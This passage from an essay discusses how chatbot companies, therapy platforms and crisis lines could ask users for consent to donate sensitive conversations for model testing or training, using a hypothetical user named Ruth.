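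The invitation is the hardest step to get right. The company could leave out anyone its classifier had flagged again recently, but it would then be tracking people's mental health to decide whom to ask. Because of the random invitations, getting one reveals nothing about the recipient, and people the classifier missed are also invited. Some people would still find any invitation intrusive, while others who wanted to help might resent never being asked. Even if few accepted, a large chatbot company would probably get enough conversations for testing.

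Suppose Ruth ticks only the box for testing, and a new model fails on her conversation. The company asks clinicians to write 200 conversations about feeling like a burden and trains the model on them. This keeps its promise, because none of her words entered the training data. She might be glad, or she might feel that the company had used her to train the model after all. The company should explain this possibility in the invitation, before she chooses.

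The arrangement would need to change for other services. A therapy platform's client might find it hard to refuse a therapist she depends on, so someone else should ask, preferably after treatment ends. A crisis line often can't contact its callers afterward, so it could end each conversation by giving the caller a code to use if they later want to donate the transcript. Crisis Text Line already lets people delete their data by texting a word, so a second word for donation would be easy to add. The line would have to keep the transcript until the caller decided, and some callers would reasonably prefer that it didn't.
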